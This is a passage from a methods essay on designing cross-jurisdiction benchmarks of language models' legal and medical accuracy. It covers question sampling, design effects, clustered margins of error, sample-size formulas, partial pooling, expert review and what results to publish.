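These objections matter less if the evaluator draws jurisdictions at random within each group. Badly chosen groups make the result less precise, but they don't bias it as long as the evaluator weights each group correctly. Each jurisdiction's legal family is worth recording even if the evaluator groups jurisdictions by coverage.

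### Choosing questions by local need

A good sample of places can still give misleading scores if the questions don't reflect what people there need. In CPGBench, 45 per cent of WHO's recommendations concern preventive medicine, while most of Australia's concern internal medicine. A model's score for Australia therefore mostly measures how well it handles internal medicine. The mix of specialties depends on what each body chose to publish, which may differ from what brings people to a clinic.

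Olatunji and colleagues listed 472 conditions, symptoms and complaints common in African communities and used them to prompt contributors for questions a patient might ask. For law, an evaluator could compile a similar list of common problems from the records of legal aid offices, labour offices and courts. These records leave out people who never seek help, so a household survey would be better where one exists.

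Adapting a foreign test takes less work than writing a new one. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) sorts HealthBench's conversations and grading criteria into those that suit Japanese care, those that need changes and those that don't apply. This removes unsuitable questions, but it can't show which questions Japanese patients ask that HealthBench leaves out. A test could combine matched problems, for comparing jurisdictions, with local problems chosen by how often they arise and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

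### Many places or many questions

An evaluator who can ask 1,000 questions could ask 100 about each of ten jurisdictions or 20 about each of fifty. The second plan gives a much better estimate of average accuracy across all jurisdictions. Questions about the same jurisdiction tend to have similar results, because a model trained on little text about it will get many of them wrong. Each extra question about that jurisdiction therefore adds less information than a question about a new one.

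The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of questions per place, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between places. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same information. The table assumes that ρ is 0.05 and average accuracy is 70 per cent.

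| Plan | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 places, 100 questions each | 5.95 | 168 | ±6.9 points |
| 50 places, 20 questions each | 1.95 | 513 | ±4.0 points |

At 70 per cent accuracy, a ρ of 0.05 means that the true accuracies of different places have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If ρ is 0.10, the two plans are equivalent to only 92 and 345 independent questions. The evaluator can estimate ρ with a pilot study before committing to a plan.

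Adding a place costs more than adding a question, because someone has to find experts and collect the local sources. A standard formula from survey sampling takes this into account:

best number of questions per place = √[(cost of a place ÷ cost of a question) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]

If setting up a jurisdiction takes 40 hours and each question takes one, the best number of questions per jurisdiction is about 28. A budget of 2,000 hours would then cover 29 jurisdictions and 812 questions, which give about as much information as 346 independent questions. Testing only ten jurisdictions in the same time would allow 1,600 questions, but these would give only as much information as 179 independent ones.

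#### Error bars that allow for clusters

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate a margin of error when questions come in related groups, or clusters. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new sample, and the usual margin of error is about twice as large. The clustered version adds a term:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1 ÷ *n*²) × sum of (score − average) × (other score − average)

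Here *n* is the total number of questions. The sum covers every pair of different questions in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If a model tends to get all the questions about a place right or all of them wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about each of ten places and scores 85, 82, 80, 76, 72, 68, 65, 62, 58 and 52 per cent. The average is 70 per cent, with an ordinary standard error of 1.4 points and a standard error clustered by place of 3.3 points. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about places outside the test needs the clustered error, although it tends to be too small with only ten clusters. The ordinary error is enough for an evaluator who cares only about these ten places.

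Questions can also cluster within a jurisdiction. CrossLex has about 16 questions for each set of facts. If ρ within a set were 0.3, its 6,149 questions would give as much information as about 1,100 independent ones. Translations of the same question also form a cluster. Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.9 times the ordinary ones on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and about three times the ordinary ones on a reading test with several questions per passage. *evalci* (2026) provides free software for these calculations.

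### Comparing two places

Spreading questions thinly is a poor way to find out about any one country. With 20 questions and a score of 70 per cent, the margin of error for a single place is about 20 points either way. To compare two places, the evaluator needs many more questions in each:

questions per place = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *d*²

The model's accuracies in the two jurisdictions are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *d* is the difference between them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent risk of finding one when there is none. Detecting a 10-point difference takes roughly 390 questions in each jurisdiction if both accuracies are near 50 per cent, and about 290 if they are 80 and 70 per cent. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

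Matching questions across two countries reduces the number needed, because a problem that is hard in one country is often hard in the other. If the correlation between scores on matched questions is 0.3, about 275 pairs are enough, instead of 390 questions per place. The evaluator needs more questions if they come in clusters. With groups of five about the same statute and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the 390 rises to about 700 per place.

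Asking the model each question several times also helps, especially when expert time limits the number of questions. Miller calculates that, if questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, averaging six answers to each question cuts the variance of the score by five-ninths. Further repetition adds little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Treating the six answers as if they came from six separate questions would make the margin of error look far too small.

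### Scores for places with few questions

An evaluator with 20 questions per place can still improve the estimates by borrowing information from other places. Partial pooling moves each score towards the average, and moves it further when there are fewer questions behind it:

adjusted score = *w* × the place's own score + (1 − *w*) × average of all places

*w* = *k* ÷ [*k* + (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]

Here *k* is the number of questions about the place. If the average is 70 per cent, ρ is 0.05, and one country scores 50 per cent on 20 questions, then *w* is 0.51 and the adjusted score is 60 per cent. With 100 questions, *w* would be 0.84 and the adjusted score 53 per cent.

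The adjusted scores are closer to the truth on average, because very low scores on short tests are partly bad luck. But where accuracy really is low, the adjustment hides some of the problem. It can do most harm in thinly represented jurisdictions, which tend to have the lowest accuracy and the fewest questions. Pooling a country only with similar places reduces this risk. If thinly represented jurisdictions average 55 per cent, moving the same country's score towards that figure, with *w* unchanged, gives about 52 per cent. Raw scores should appear beside the adjusted ones.

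The same approach can predict accuracy in untested jurisdictions. The evaluator fits a line relating accuracy to coverage in the sampled jurisdictions, then uses it to estimate accuracy in a new one. Even if the line is estimated perfectly, accuracy in individual jurisdictions will differ from it. If those differences have a standard deviation of seven percentage points, a prediction of 58 per cent has a likely range of 44 to 72 per cent.

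Evaluators can test the accuracy of these predictions by leaving out each sampled place in turn and predicting its score from the others. This doesn't measure accuracy for places unlike any in the sample, such as a country whose statutes are available only on paper. The predictions are useful for deciding where to test next, but a range of 28 points is too wide to show that a model is safe for a particular country.

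### Finding experts and keeping the answer key sound

Olatunji and colleagues recruited contributors through an existing online platform, medical associations and social media. They also recruited professors from medical schools in five countries. They paid $5 to $100 an hour, depending on expertise and the difficulty of the task. They capped each contributor at 300 questions to widen geographic coverage. Nigeria still supplied more than half of the expert multiple-choice questions, which a limit on each country would have prevented.

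At least two people should check each answer where possible. The CrossLex researchers chose both reviewers of each question for their knowledge of the jurisdiction. In PRBench, an independent expert agreed with 93.9 per cent of the grading criteria, but a high overall figure can hide poor agreement in one jurisdiction. Double-checking a random tenth of 1,000 questions spread over fifty jurisdictions gives each only two checks on average, so it is better to set a minimum number of double-checks for each jurisdiction.

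If only one local expert is available, a lawyer or doctor from a neighbouring country could check the answers against the source. This would catch misreadings, but probably not a missing regulation or a recent amendment.

Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend storing each source as it stood on the date of the answer. When a rule changes, the evaluator adds a question for the current rule and can keep the old one as a test of past law. For example, Britain's old and new deadlines for dismissal claims would each have a question.

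Scoring software also needs to be checked for each jurisdiction. An early version of Ovcharov's program expected Czech labels without accents, so it marked five of the seven models wrong for spelling them correctly. This lowered measured accuracy on one Czech task by up to 90 points, which a reader could easily have mistaken for poor performance on Czech law.

Keeping some questions private stops developers from training on them, and Akyürek and colleagues hold back a set for this reason. This is especially important in underrepresented jurisdictions, because if only a handful of web pages state a rule, a published answer key adds noticeably to what models can learn about it. Later models could then improve on the tested rules without improving on the rest of that country's law. But outsiders can't correct errors in a private answer key, so the evaluator could publish a sample of questions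 from every jurisdiction and let independent local reviewers inspect the rest.

### What to publish

A single global score hides the places where a model fails. OpenAI uses a subset of HealthBench to report a single rate for how often each model fails to adjust for global health context. The rate is 13.7 per cent for GPT-4o and zero for GPT-5's thinking version, but the zero doesn't establish that the model is reliable in any particular country. If ten of the conversations concerned Kenya, for instance, a model could make no errors on them and still have a true error rate there as high as 26 per cent.

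An evaluator should publish at least the following:

- the list of eligible places, how the draw worked, and which places dropped out
- for each place and subject, the number of questions and clusters, the accuracy with its margin of error, and the share of questions the model declined
- the average weighted by users and the average weighted by countries
- the result for the worst-served group, defined in advance, next to those averages
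- the date of each answer key and the level of agreement between local reviewers

If a place has too few questions for a useful score, its result can count towards its group without appearing in a ranking.

### Cost and automatically written questions

By Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate, 1,000 questions across fifty places would take experts 500 to 1,000 hours. At pay rates in Olatunji and colleagues' range, that work would cost $2,500 to $100,000, excluding setup for each place and grading the answers. Detecting a 10-point difference between any two of the places would take about 19,500 questions in total and up to 19,500 hours.

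Most research groups probably couldn't run the larger study, but they could run the smaller one. PRBench already has 1,100 questions written by experts, so a test of the smaller size mainly requires choosing different places. Taranukhin and Shwartz answer the objection about cost by arguing that coarse evaluation is cheaper only because it hides the risks of using a model. That is a good reply to a company that sells a chatbot in all fifty places, but a university group with less money could limit the test to one subject, such as dismissal or malaria, or test a different random set of places each year.

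Having a language model write the questions would save much more. Tan and colleagues produced conversations this way, and the 56 clinicians who checked them judged more than 99 per cent suitable and nearly all of the information extracted from the guidelines correct. But the guidelines came from places that publish them online in three widely used languages. A model may misread the law of a country it has little information about, and it can't write questions from a gazette that nobody has scanned.

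Questions built from official records can also contain their answers. Ovcharov's benchmark asks models to identify the type of a court document, which is often printed in the text. A keyword search alone identified the type correctly for 96 per cent of Dutch documents but only 66 per cent of Polish ones. When he removed the words that revealed the type from the Dutch documents, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3 32B, fell from 99.8 to 52.3 per cent. Differences between the two countries' original scores would therefore partly reflect how plainly their courts label documents.

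An overall check can miss a failure in one place. If 0.5 per cent of the questions are faulty in each of 49 places and 25 per cent are faulty in the fiftieth, the overall error rate is only about 1 per cent. The evaluator should therefore check a random sample from every place. If a local expert examines 59 questions and finds no faults, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of that place's questions are faulty. With only 20 or 30 questions per place, the expert may as well check them all. Using the model would then save drafting time, and a local expert would still approve every answer.
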